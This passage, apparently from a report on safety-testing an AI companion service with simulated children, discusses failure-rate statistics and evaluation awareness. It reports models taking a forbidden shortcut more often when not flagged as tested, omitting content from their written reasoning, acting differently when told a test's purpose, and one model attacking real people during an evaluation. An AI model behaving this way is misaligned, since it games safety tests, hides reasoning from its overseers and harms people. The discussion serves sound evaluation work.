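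Testing with past chats would not remove the need for simulated children. A new companion service has no past chats, and an existing one doesn't know which of its adult accounts belong to minors, so it couldn't calculate how many minors it missed. Replaying intimate chats also raises privacy concerns, even if nobody outside the company reads them.

Rare harms are a problem for both methods. Replayed chats reveal only behaviour that is common enough to appear in the sample. Targeted tests can look for rarer behaviour but can't easily show how often it happens. Even if 1,000 chats produce no failures, the true rate could be 0.3%, because a system with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. A service with a million such chats a month could have 3,000 failures a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 chats without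 a failure.

Any result applies only to the version the company tested, because a new model, a changed instruction or a different filter setting can alter it. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously after release, partly because many more people are then looking for weaknesses. A company could run a short set of chats after every change and the full set before each major release.

### When the model recognises the test

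Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, that the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.3, differed between tests and real use. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones in noticing tests.

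A model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would, so the 96% doesn't measure how many results are wrong. It also comes from a single model and may not apply to companion chats. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The institute found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

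Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when examined. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

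In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one test, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the test measured behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Developers could do more to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found that this awareness had shaped a real choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

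Test recognition weakens the 2025 safety case's assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does after release. Clymer and colleagues defended this assumption partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer making the same argument now would need newer evidence.

For the companion service, the purpose of the test may be the bigger giveaway. If a simulated 14-year-old mentions homework in every other message, the tester's aim is fairly obvious, and the model may stop the role-play more reliably than it would for a real child. The company can check for this by making some scripts subtler, and by running the same chats with and without a line saying they are a test. If the scores differ a lot, the company shouldn't rely on the better one.

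A failure still counts if the model has recognised the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident in which a model attacked real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recommended treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the companion carries on with the role-play because it has decided that the 14-year-old is fictional, the company should record a miss, since the model could wrongly decide the same about a real child.
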